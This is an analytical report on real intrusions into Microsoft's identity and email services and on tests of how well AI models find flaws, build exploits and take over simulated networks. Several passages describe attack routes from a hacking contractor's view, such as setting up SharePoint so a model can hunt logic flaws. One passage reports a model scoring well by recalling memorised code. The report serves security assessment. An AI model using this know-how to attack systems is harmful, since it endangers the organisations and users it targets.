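Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group, broke into Microsoft's own email without any reported use of a software flaw. From late November 2023, the group tried likely passwords on many accounts until it got into an old account in a test tenant (Microsoft, 2024). An old test application still had extensive rights in Microsoft's main environment, and the group used it to give its own applications access to mailboxes, as Microsoft (2024) explained in guidance for other victims. The group copied emails and documents from senior executives and from staff in departments such as security and legal affairs before Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after it began.

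Microsoft said the group then used information from the stolen emails to enter some of its source code stores and internal systems, in an update reproduced in *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (Dissent, 2024). It had found no evidence that the group had compromised the systems it hosts for customers. But Microsoft's mail also contained customers' information. *ED 24-02* (CISA, 2024), an emergency directive to US government agencies, disclosed that the group had taken correspondence between those agencies and Microsoft.

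### The flaw that could have opened almost every tenant

In July 2025 the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID that reached even further than the one Storm-0558 had used. Mollema explains in *One Token to rule them all* that Microsoft's services used a special kind of token to act for users when dealing with one another. An old interface to Entra ID did not properly check which tenant such a token came from, so anyone with a tenant of their own could have impersonated any user, including the top administrators, in almost any other tenant. The likely exceptions were the separate clouds for certain governments, which Mollema could not test. An attacker who impersonated a top administrator could then have reached the victim's Exchange Online mail, SharePoint files and computing resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

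Customers had no setting that would have stopped this. The tokens bypassed a tenant's sign-in rules, and reading its directory left no record, although changing anything usually did. Organisations that work together often give each other's staff guest accounts, and Mollema believed an attacker could have followed these links from one tenant to the next. He estimated that the information needed to compromise most of the world's tenants could have been collected within minutes. He tested the individual steps only in his own test tenants, so nobody has confirmed that speed in practice.

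Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide on 17 July. Microsoft added further restrictions on 6 August and published the flaw on 4 September under the public catalogue number CVE-2025-55241. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025) lists the maximum severity score of 10. Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's Security Response Center told The Stack that the company had found no evidence of abuse. His statement carries some weight because Microsoft's internal records should show more than its customers could see, but outsiders can't check it.

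More flaws with scores at or near the maximum of 10 followed in 2026. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42901* (2026), an entry in a security company's list of flaws, describes one in Entra ID that scored 10 and required no account to exploit. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-69836* gives a score of 10 to a flaw that could have let an outsider run code, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-83941* (2026) gives another flaw 9.9. All three entries list the flaws as not exploited. Microsoft first labeled the second flaw as exploited, but Circuit Magazine reports that the company withdrew the label the next day, so early news stories about attacks through that flaw are unreliable.

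Attackers did exploit a less serious flaw in Entra Connect Health, a service that monitors the link between an organisation's own directory and the cloud. Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data* (2026) reports that Microsoft introduced the flaw on 23 July 2026, did not find it until 9 November and fixed it ten days later. The intruders read technical contacts' email addresses and some details of tenants' set-up, but no passwords, tokens or keys. Microsoft has not disclosed who the intruders were or how many tenants they reached. The main danger is that administrators are more likely to believe a fake warning if it contains true details about their own systems.

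### Who has to install the fix

A cloud provider can fix a flaw for all customers at once. Microsoft closed Mollema's flaw in three days without asking customers to do anything, whereas each owner of a SharePoint server had to install fixes separately and possibly replace keys. An exploit for customer-run software therefore keeps working on some servers long after a fix exists. An exploit for a shared cloud service may reach far more victims, but it stops working once the provider fixes the flaw.

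Customer-run software is also easier to study in secret. A contractor can install SharePoint on its own machine and have a model search the code for months. Entra ID's code stays on Microsoft's servers, so the contractor has to look for flaws by experimenting on the live service, where Microsoft might notice. Mollema still found his flaw this way, by varying tokens in tenants he controlled, and Microsoft thinks Storm-0558 used test tenants to work out how to get around its protections. An AI agent could try many more variations than a person could, but the extra activity would be easier to detect.

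Cloud flaws are harder to count because, as the Cyber Safety Review Board found, providers do not always publish flaws they can fix without their customers' help. Public records therefore probably miss some of the most serious ones, so a short list of known cloud flaws is weak evidence that they are rare.

### How often intruders start with an exploit

Exploits are the most common way in for attackers in most recent counts, but they start only about a third of intrusions. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the company's 2025 investigations, puts their share at 32%. Phishing by telephone accounted for 11%, an earlier compromise for 10%, stolen credentials for 9% and phishing by email for 6% (SecurityWeek; Mandiant, 2026). These percentages leave out cases where investigators could not identify the way in (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant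 finds*).

Verizon's annual report on data breaches gives a similar result. In its 2026 edition, 31% of breaches began with exploits, up from 20% a year earlier, and 13% began with credential abuse, Security Point Break (2026) reports. The edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 and is the first in 19 years in which stolen credentials were not the most common starting point, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The share for credentials fell partly because Verizon now separately counts pretexting, in which an attacker deceives someone with an invented story.

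Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team found that 65% of break-ins across more than 750 investigations began with techniques aimed at people's identities, according to Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026). That total combines phishing, stolen credentials, password guessing and insiders. Mandiant's figures for phishing and stolen credentials add up to only 26%, so Unit 42's broader category doesn't explain the whole gap between the two companies' figures. The companies also have different customers and may classify the same case differently. Cisco Talos, the network company's security research arm, found that phishing was the most common way in during early 2026, accounting for over a third of cases where it could identify the entry method.

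These figures are an imperfect guide to contractors because they count exploits against any product, including firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network, not just sign-in, email and document systems. Most of the activity is also not espionage. Mandiant classed 16% of the groups it tracked in 2025 as espionage groups, up from 8% in 2024.

The counts do show that a contractor without a working exploit has several alternatives, since it can phish its targets, guess passwords or buy stolen ones. Storm-0558 began phishing its earlier victims almost as soon as Microsoft revoked the key. Better exploits would therefore add most where those methods fail, as they might against a ministry that trains its staff and uses phishing-resistant sign-in. A new exploit would have added much less against an organisation like Microsoft in 2023, which had an old test account that a guessed password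 could open.

### What intruders do with the access

Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard spied on their victims but left the victims' systems running. The harm from espionage depends on what the spies learn and how they use it. A government that reads its counterpart's mail before a negotiation may get a better deal, but the victim may never know whether it did. Reliable cost estimates are hard to find because a victim can add up the bills for investigators and new servers but can't easily put a price on a weaker negotiating position.

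A contractor that steals a company's designs or customer records for profit can sell them to several buyers, and the company may lose business to a competitor years later. Extortion is easier to notice because the attacker has to tell the victim about it. Storm-2603 deployed ransomware using the same SharePoint flaws that the two state groups were exploiting, and Sri Lanka CERT reports that criminals have also used a SharePoint flaw in ransomware campaigns in 2026. Ransomware victims can lose the use of their files for weeks, even if they pay.

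Disruptive attacks can cost the most. In 2017, Russian military hackers hid destructive software, known as NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread through whole networks using stolen administrator credentials and a known Windows flaw, and made files unrecoverable. It reached multinational companies far from Ukraine, and a White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. An espionage group with network-wide access could often do similar damage to the organisations it has entered, but it would lose them as a source of information.

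Most contractors sell information, so they usually have good reason to keep their victims' systems running. They have far less control over what others do after discovering the same flaw. In both 2021 and 2025, other groups quickly followed the first attackers, some with different aims. The total harm from a contractor's exploit could therefore depend less on whom the contractor targets than on how many servers are still unpatched when criminals learn to use it.

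## Tests of whether models can find flaws and build exploits

A contractor that wants to break into a SharePoint server needs an exploit, unless it already has a password or key. Researchers have tested whether AI models can build exploits, and the best models now can for some browsers and operating systems. Finding a flaw, proving that an attacker can trigger it and building a working exploit are separate achievements, so the results are easy to misread.

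A model finds a flaw when it identifies input that a program mishandles. It proves the flaw with a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the mistake on demand, usually crashing the program. Crashing a server can take it offline, but to read the mail stored on it, an attacker needs an exploit that uses the mistake to gain control, such as the ability to run commands on the server.

Modern defences make exploits hard to build. Operating systems load programs at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know where to write. Browsers run each website's code in a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage if an attacker takes over that code. Attackers often have to chain several flaws together to get past these defences. The chain should also work on the first attempt, because a crash may alert the victim.

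Most tests use memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch. A crash is clear evidence of such a flaw. Logic flaws are harder to test for because the program runs normally but allows something it should forbid. An example is the missing check that let Storm-0558 open business mailboxes with a consumer key.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic test. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model to find a security flaw, and left it to read the code and run experiments. They ran many copies in parallel, each starting from a different file, and had another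 copy filter out unimportant reports.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines over a network. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw that the researchers thought would be hard to exploit.

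The browser maker Mozilla has confirmed many of Mythos Preview's findings. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* credits an early version of the model with finding 271 flaws that Firefox 150 fixed. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks. Some of the 271 flaws are not enough on their own to take over a computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that these only let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox after using another flaw to take over the code inside it.

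The difference between the two models was much larger for exploits. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs websites' code, and the model built a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. Many of the successful attempts used the same flaws, and the test left out the browser's sandbox.

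A broader test covered about a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview, run once on each of roughly 7,000 places where these programs accept input, took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. Mythos Preview's success rate was low, but a contractor that can afford thousands of runs may need only one success.

Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing server and, with no human help after the first request, built an exploit that gave complete control of the server from across the network. Several defences that would normally have blocked the exploit did not cover that part of the code. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them. It did build nearly a dozen exploit chains that gave complete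 control to someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine, so a contractor could use them only after breaking in some other way.

The researchers also gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 that looked promising and built working exploits for more than half of them. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

The amount of human involvement varied. The model built the FreeBSD exploit on its own. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for exploits in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning. Researchers worked with the model to make some browser exploits more powerful, and in one case they produced a webpage that could give an attacker control of a visitor's operating system. That result reflects expert help as well as the model's ability.

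Outsiders could check only a small part of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports and exploits, which will let it prove later that it had those documents at the time. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the fingerprints don't prove anything about what the documents contain.

### Benchmarks that check exploits automatically

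Benchmarks give every model the same tasks, so they allow fairer comparisons than a developer's chosen examples, but keeping them hard enough is difficult. In its formal report on Mythos Preview, called a system card, Anthropic said the model solved every puzzle in Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking contests. Two harder benchmarks appeared within weeks.

ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests models on 41 patched flaws in V8, which runs websites' code in Chrome and Edge. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that software then checks for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running the attacker's own code. The software repeats the more advanced exploits with different memory layouts,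 so a lucky guess about where something is stored will fail.

In May 2026 Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model reached it on any flaw with the same tools. That level means control of one browser tab, and a real attacker would still have to escape the browser's sandbox. One exploit worked almost every time, although the public exploits for the same flaw were unreliable. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had discussed that exploit's approach with another expert and dismissed it as too complex.

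ExploitGym is broader, with 898 fixed flaws from open-source projects, V8 and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to build an exploit and retrieve a secret it can read only by gaining unauthorised access. A second model checks that the exploit uses the intended flaw. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, about 17%, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The standard test switches off important defences, so the model would succeed less often against the same software in normal use.

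In CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, a model only has to produce an input that triggers a known flaw in the old version of a program and not in the fixed version, so a high score is weak evidence that it can build exploits. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* reports a score of 88.45% for the company's own flaw-finding system in May 2026, about five points above the next entry. Scores also depend on how much information the model gets. noze's *GLM-5.3* cites results in which one older model's success rate rose from 3.45% to 17.12% as researchers told it more about each flaw.

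More recent results suggest that other models have caught up with Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview did so in 56. These success rates are much lower than the May result of 21 out of 41 because they are calculated per attempt, whereas the May result counts a flaw as solved if any attempt on it succeeded.

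Attempts at the same flaw are not independent. If they were, ten attempts at a success rate of 50 in 410 would produce at least one exploit about 73% of the time. In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview triggered seven of 18 Firefox flaws in all 50 trials, so some flaws are easy for a model, while repeated attempts at others may never succeed.

A personal blog post, *a year to fix security*, gives ExploitBench scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These scores are second-hand, but if Astra's is right, ExploitBench can no longer measure improvements at the frontier. The benchmark gives partial credit for partial exploits, which helps explain how GLM-5.3 can score over 50% and still fail to build a complete exploit in most attempts. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better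 than GLM-5.3 in Z.ai's own tests.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra "Critical"

In September 2026 OpenAI said that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The framework defines which abilities OpenAI considers dangerous enough to require extra protection. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) summarises the level as the ability to find and exploit zero-days independently across many well-defended systems.

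Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model meets the definition if, with suitable tools and no human intervention, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

The first part describes almost exactly what a state-linked hacking contractor would want. It is a stricter standard than ExploitBench, which gives the model a known flaw and its patch. According to Kovacs' headline, Astra crossed the threshold after finding zero-days, so the rating is based at least partly on flaws that nobody had given the model.

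However, the definition leaves OpenAI to judge how many systems count as "many" and what makes a system hardened enough. A company could reasonably apply the label early as a precaution, and could also benefit from advertising its model as the most capable. The rating alone doesn't show how often Astra succeeds, what each exploit costs or whether the model can exploit sign-in and email products. It is good evidence that a developer with full access to the model takes the ability seriously, but it can't replace published results.

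### Turning fixes into exploits

Contractors often use N-days, and a published fix gives a model much less code to search. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested this on both open-source and closed-source software. For Windows, they used 21 kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. The model had the program before and after the fix, an automatic reconstruction of the code, the public names of its functions and Microsoft's short advisory, but not the original source code.

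Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws and built full exploits for eight, which gave an ordinary user the highest level of control over the machine. The researchers reran each exploit on a fresh machine to confirm that it worked, and another model checked for cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 15 of the flaws but could not build a full exploit for any of them, so a model's ability to crash a program was a poor guide to its ability to take over that program.

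The eight exploits cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each. i-Soon charged at least five times that per-exploit cost for one email inbox, but the exploit figure excludes staff, test machines and the cost of using the exploit. All eight also require an attacker who is already inside. They would help a contractor who has tricked one employee into running a program and now wants control of the computer, but not one trying to break into a well-protected mail server from outside.

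Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws less likely or unlikely to lead to exploits. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and built a full exploit for one rated unlikely. Organisations that use such ratings to decide which fixes can wait may leave more dangerous flaws unpatched than they realise.

The same researchers tested 18 fixes for Firefox's code engine. Mythos Preview built exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla had published that fix in its source code 18 days before it released the repaired browser. But the test used the engine alone, without the rest of Firefox's defences.

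#### Epoch AI's test of an open-weight model

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, ran a more realistic test with a model that anyone can download. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 simple tools, a current version of Firefox and only the information that was public when that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. The model then had up to 48 hours to build a webpage that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker.

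Mozilla publishes its security fixes among ordinary changes and does not label them. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 picked out the relevant fixes itself and used them to build exploits for all six Firefox versions current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The fastest exploit took about 12 hours, and each version cost about $1,000 in computing.

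To attack the most recent versions, the model needed a flaw revealed by a published fix (an N-day) and an unpublished flaw (a zero-day) to get past Firefox's protections. KIberblick reports that the model found the zero-day by itself in every attempt. The attacks on those versions all relied on this flaw, so one fix could break all of them. Epoch reported the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Epoch expects this to make similar attacks harder.

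The $1,000 figure also excludes most of Epoch's spending. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on model use for the Firefox research, including early experiments and building a realistic offline environment, and six successful attacks at $1,000 each account for only about $6,000 of that. A contractor starting from nothing would have to pay some of the remaining costs, though it could reuse the set-up for later versions. Epoch spent about another $100,000 on Chrome without a comparable success, but the researchers warn that better instructions or a stronger model might change that.

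A successful attack of this kind could also matter for sign-in systems, because browsers store the cookies that keep people signed in. An attacker who copies a person's cookie may be able to use some services as that person without the password. A stolen cookie normally gives access to one person's accounts, but an administrator's cookie could give access to much more. The attacker still has to get the right person to visit the webpage before a Firefox update fixes the flaw.

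#### Where open-weight models still fail

An exploit for Firefox can work on many computers because they run the same program, but servers differ more between organisations. Hacktron's *php2shell* describes a test in which the security company gave five models a working exploit for the PHP flaws disclosed in October 2026. Each model had to adapt the exploit to MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, set up as an organisation might run it.

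Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 got the exploit to work locally but had not broken into the remote server after more than 20 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the other two open-weight models, did not complete the first stage. Hacktron sells security services and tested only one exploit on one set-up, so this is weak evidence about open-weight models in general. The test does show that a lot of work can remain after someone publishes an exploit, and that work could decide whether a contractor gets in.

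Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 suggest the opposite. Kumari reports that its smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, chained two known flaws into a Chrome exploit for $20.40, with eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention. The researchers told the model which flaws to use, whereas Epoch's Chrome test required it to find its own. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to give more weight to Epoch's results where the two sets of tests overlap.

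Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary with the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines results from several tests and places GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best closed models. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos Preview's level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came out about three months later, in August, and nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test, ExploitBench.

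### How much the test conditions help the models

Percentages from different tests are not comparable, because the models start with different information and have to achieve different things.

| Test | What the model has to produce | Important help or simplification |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | An input that triggers a known flaw | Source code and, in the usual version, a description of the flaw |
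| ExploitBench | Control of the engine that runs websites' code | The patch, with no need to escape the browser's own sandbox |
| ExploitGym | An exploit that retrieves a protected secret | A triggering input, with important defences switched off |
| Windows fixes, Xiao and colleagues | Full control of a machine | An ordinary account on the machine and public function names |
| Firefox fixes, Ament and colleagues | A webpage that steals a visitor's file | Public source code and a test environment that experts had built |

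A fair objection to these tests is that researchers choose targets that suit the models. Anthropic concentrated on memory-safety flaws partly because its team knows how to check them, and Epoch's opposite results for Firefox and Chrome show how much the target matters. But browsers and operating systems are difficult targets, because experts have examined them for years and removed most of the simple flaws. Less-tested business software may therefore contain easier ones.

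Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports that some cheaper models are usually right when they identify a flaw but miss most of the flaws present. Those misses are a serious problem for a company trying to secure its whole product, but a contractor can tolerate them if it can choose its targets and needs only one way in.

Another objection is that the models may remember the answers. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, which planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can find the planted flaw by comparing the two versions. Memorization casts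 doubt on scores for old flaws in public code, but it can't explain how models found zero-days or built exploits for Windows flaws that became public after the models' training ended.

The tests also rely on expert help that the success counts don't reflect. Specialists build the test machines, choose the tasks and decide whether an unexpected result is genuine. A beginner using a model would often lack these skills, but an established contractor probably has some of them, so this reliance on experts matters less for contractors. Checking whether an exploit works also takes little expertise, because the team can try it on its own copy of the software.

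Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all published results about systems they had built and had a commercial interest in. Outside checks reduce the risk of bias for some of these results. Mozilla fixed the Firefox flaws, and ExploitBench's creators checked the records of Anthropic's runs. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has used ExploitBench in its assessment of GLM-5.2. Epoch's experiment is particularly useful because Epoch did not develop the model.

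These tests show that a model can do work that used to require scarce specialists, but none measures how much more a contractor that already employs such specialists would achieve with a model. Carlini and colleagues report that expert testers thought some of Mythos Preview's exploits would have taken them weeks, while the model took hours. However, experts can misjudge how long a job would take, and no group of similar experts tried the same tasks without a model.

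### Sign-in, email and document software

Microsoft has provided some of the most direct evidence about identity systems. On 12 May 2026 it announced that its AI system for finding flaws, MDASH, had helped its researchers find 16 flaws in Windows' networking and sign-in software. Microsoft rated four of them critical. One was in Netlogon, which handles sign-ins on Active Directory networks. An attacker could reach the flaw without an account, and a working exploit might have given them control of a server that checks sign-ins for a whole organisation.

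MDASH uses more than 100 specialised AI agents and several models. Some agents look for flaws, others debate whether the findings are real, and others try to produce an input that triggers the flaw. Microsoft got its CyberGym score with generally available models, so a contractor could probably obtain models capable of that work. The contractor would have more trouble copying the search of Windows, because MDASH reads Microsoft's private source code and uses tools that its Windows experts built for particular components.

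Microsoft tested MDASH on a driver it had never published, into which its staff had put 21 flaws, to rule out memorised answers. The system found all 21 and raised no false alarms. It also found 96% of 28 past flaws in one Windows component and all seven in another. In these tests, MDASH found flaws and, where possible, produced inputs that trigger them. Microsoft does not report that MDASH built a full exploit for Netlogon.

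The closest evidence for productivity software comes from Rapid7, whose expert researchers used publicly available models to help find two SharePoint flaws that attackers later exploited. The case shows that AI can contribute to a real SharePoint attack, but it doesn't show what a model could do alone.

The lack of public source code is probably a smaller obstacle to analyzing SharePoint and Exchange than to analyzing the Windows kernel. Much of both products runs on .NET, a Microsoft platform whose compiled programs keep many of the names and much of the structure of their source code, so standard tools can often turn the programs back into readable code. A model that can compare two versions of the Windows kernel should also be able to compare two versions of SharePoint.

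The best reason to doubt that success on browsers carries over fully to these products is the kind of flaw they contain. Because .NET prevents most memory-safety mistakes, their serious flaws tend to be logic flaws, such as a missing check or misplaced trust in outside data. The model gets no crash as a sign that it is on the right track. It has to work out who should be allowed to do what, often across several connected services, and Google has observed that models struggle with complex authorisation logic in enterprise software.

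Exploits for logic flaws usually don't need to defeat memory defences and tend to work every time. Building an exploit may therefore be easier for SharePoint than for Firefox, even if finding the flaw is harder. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found several ways to bypass sign-in checks in web applications, including some that gave a stranger administrator rights. They could not name the applications because none of the flaws had a fix yet.

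A contractor can also make logic flaws easier for a model to recognise. It can create an ordinary user and an administrator on its own copy of SharePoint, then have the model look for a way to read the administrator's files as the ordinary user. If the model succeeds, it has found a real flaw, and no expert has to confirm it.

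## Tests of whether models can take over a whole network

A working SharePoint exploit gives a contractor control of one server. To take over the whole organisation, the contractor still has to reach the identity system by using stolen credentials and gaining higher privileges. It also has to avoid detection, because a security team that notices the intrusion can disconnect the server and change the passwords. Much of this work needs no further software flaw, since an administrator's password saved on the wrong machine is just as useful to an intruder when the network is fully patched.

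On an Active Directory network, an intruder usually wants control of a domain, which is a group of accounts and machines under the same administrators. The servers that check sign-ins hold the records for every account in the domain, so an intruder who fully controls one of these servers can act as any user in the domain. Some organisations divide their domains among separate forests, so that control of the office network, for example, does not automatically give an intruder control of the research network.

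Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put tasks in sequence, follow a branching operation or recover from their own errors. Small error rates also compound over a long attack. If an attack had 32 steps and a model succeeded at each one 95% of the time (an invented figure), it would complete all 32 only about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish about 72% of the time. In a real attack, a model can improve its chances by retrying a step or looking for another route, but a modest gain in reliability at each step can still raise its overall success rate from low to high.

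### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test how well AI models can carry out whole attacks on a simulated computer network. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The steps include surveying the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing credentials, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar programs operate.

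The model has standard security-testing tools and can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. By comparison, a real operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*.

The table gives the results for this range and for Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI built later.

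| Model | Range | Complete attacks | Typical progress or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | About 22 steps on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | |
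| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | Median of 42.6 hours and $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Median of 15.4 hours and $168 |

The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on this range could be chance, because ten attempts give only a rough success rate. A model that succeeds three times in ten could plausibly have a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before, which makes a real improvement more likely. The figure for GPT-5.5 has also changed from an earlier count of two successes in ten, reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

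The same tests show that a whole attack is harder for models than a single task. AISI also sets models separate exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, and Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time, although AISI thinks each would take an expert at least eight hours. But even the newer version of Mythos Preview failed four of ten attempts at The Last Ones. The models were still making progress when they reached the 100-million-token limit, so a contractor willing to pay for more tokens might get better results than those published.

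But the range is much easier to attack than a well-run network. It is small, and the model starts with access to it. It has no defenders or security software to block the attack, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks to which it already had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

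### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber range with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. The designers followed many recommended security practices and did not plant a route for the model to find, as they had in The Last Ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a fictional research company with three Active Directory forests for its office, management and research systems. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and the machines ran software that blocks suspicious activity.

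The models started with a network connection but no login details. They had to recover the scrambled form of the password for the research domain's built-in administrator account, which would give them control of that domain's Windows systems.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run except one that an unrelated technical fault cut short. Twelve runs are a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would solve the range in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this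 network is probably higher than 78%.

How the models worked is as important as their score. They formed ideas about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test those ideas, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. The ability matters to contractors because every organisation's network is different, and known tricks stop working once an organisation has fixed the usual mistakes.

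GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely on Zero Energy despite doing well on easier tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time in its simulated network attacks, and GPT-6 Astra 100%. A high score on a weakly defended network is therefore poor evidence of how a model will perform against a better-defended one, and a contractor limited to a slightly older model could lose far more ability than the easier scores suggest.

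#### How realistic the network was

A mistake in the range's router helped the models by letting them reach protected internal services directly, when AISI had meant them to break into outward-facing machines first. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this an unintended "position of assumed compromise". The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the models could have got in from outside. This matters less for a contractor who already has a foothold inside the network, through a SharePoint exploit or a phished employee. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

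AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections that don't work well in its kind of simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, protects stored login secrets. The test's goal was to obtain such a secret, so turning off Credential Guard may have made it easier. The machines lacked any fixes released from September 2026 onwards. AISI also switched off the models' own safeguards, so the results apply to an attacker who has already got past them.

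Other features made Zero Energy harder than many real networks. It had no careless users and none of the forgotten accounts and ageing machines that organisations accumulate over the years. Midnight Blizzard, for example, got into Microsoft through an old test account. The National Cyber Security Centre thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

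Zero Energy also had no cloud identity service, and AISI notes that fully on-premises networks are now unusual. For a contractor whose target uses Entra ID and Exchange Online, the range tests only part of the job, because it does not test whether a model could get from an office network into a Microsoft 365 tenant, or find a badly configured application that already has broad rights there.

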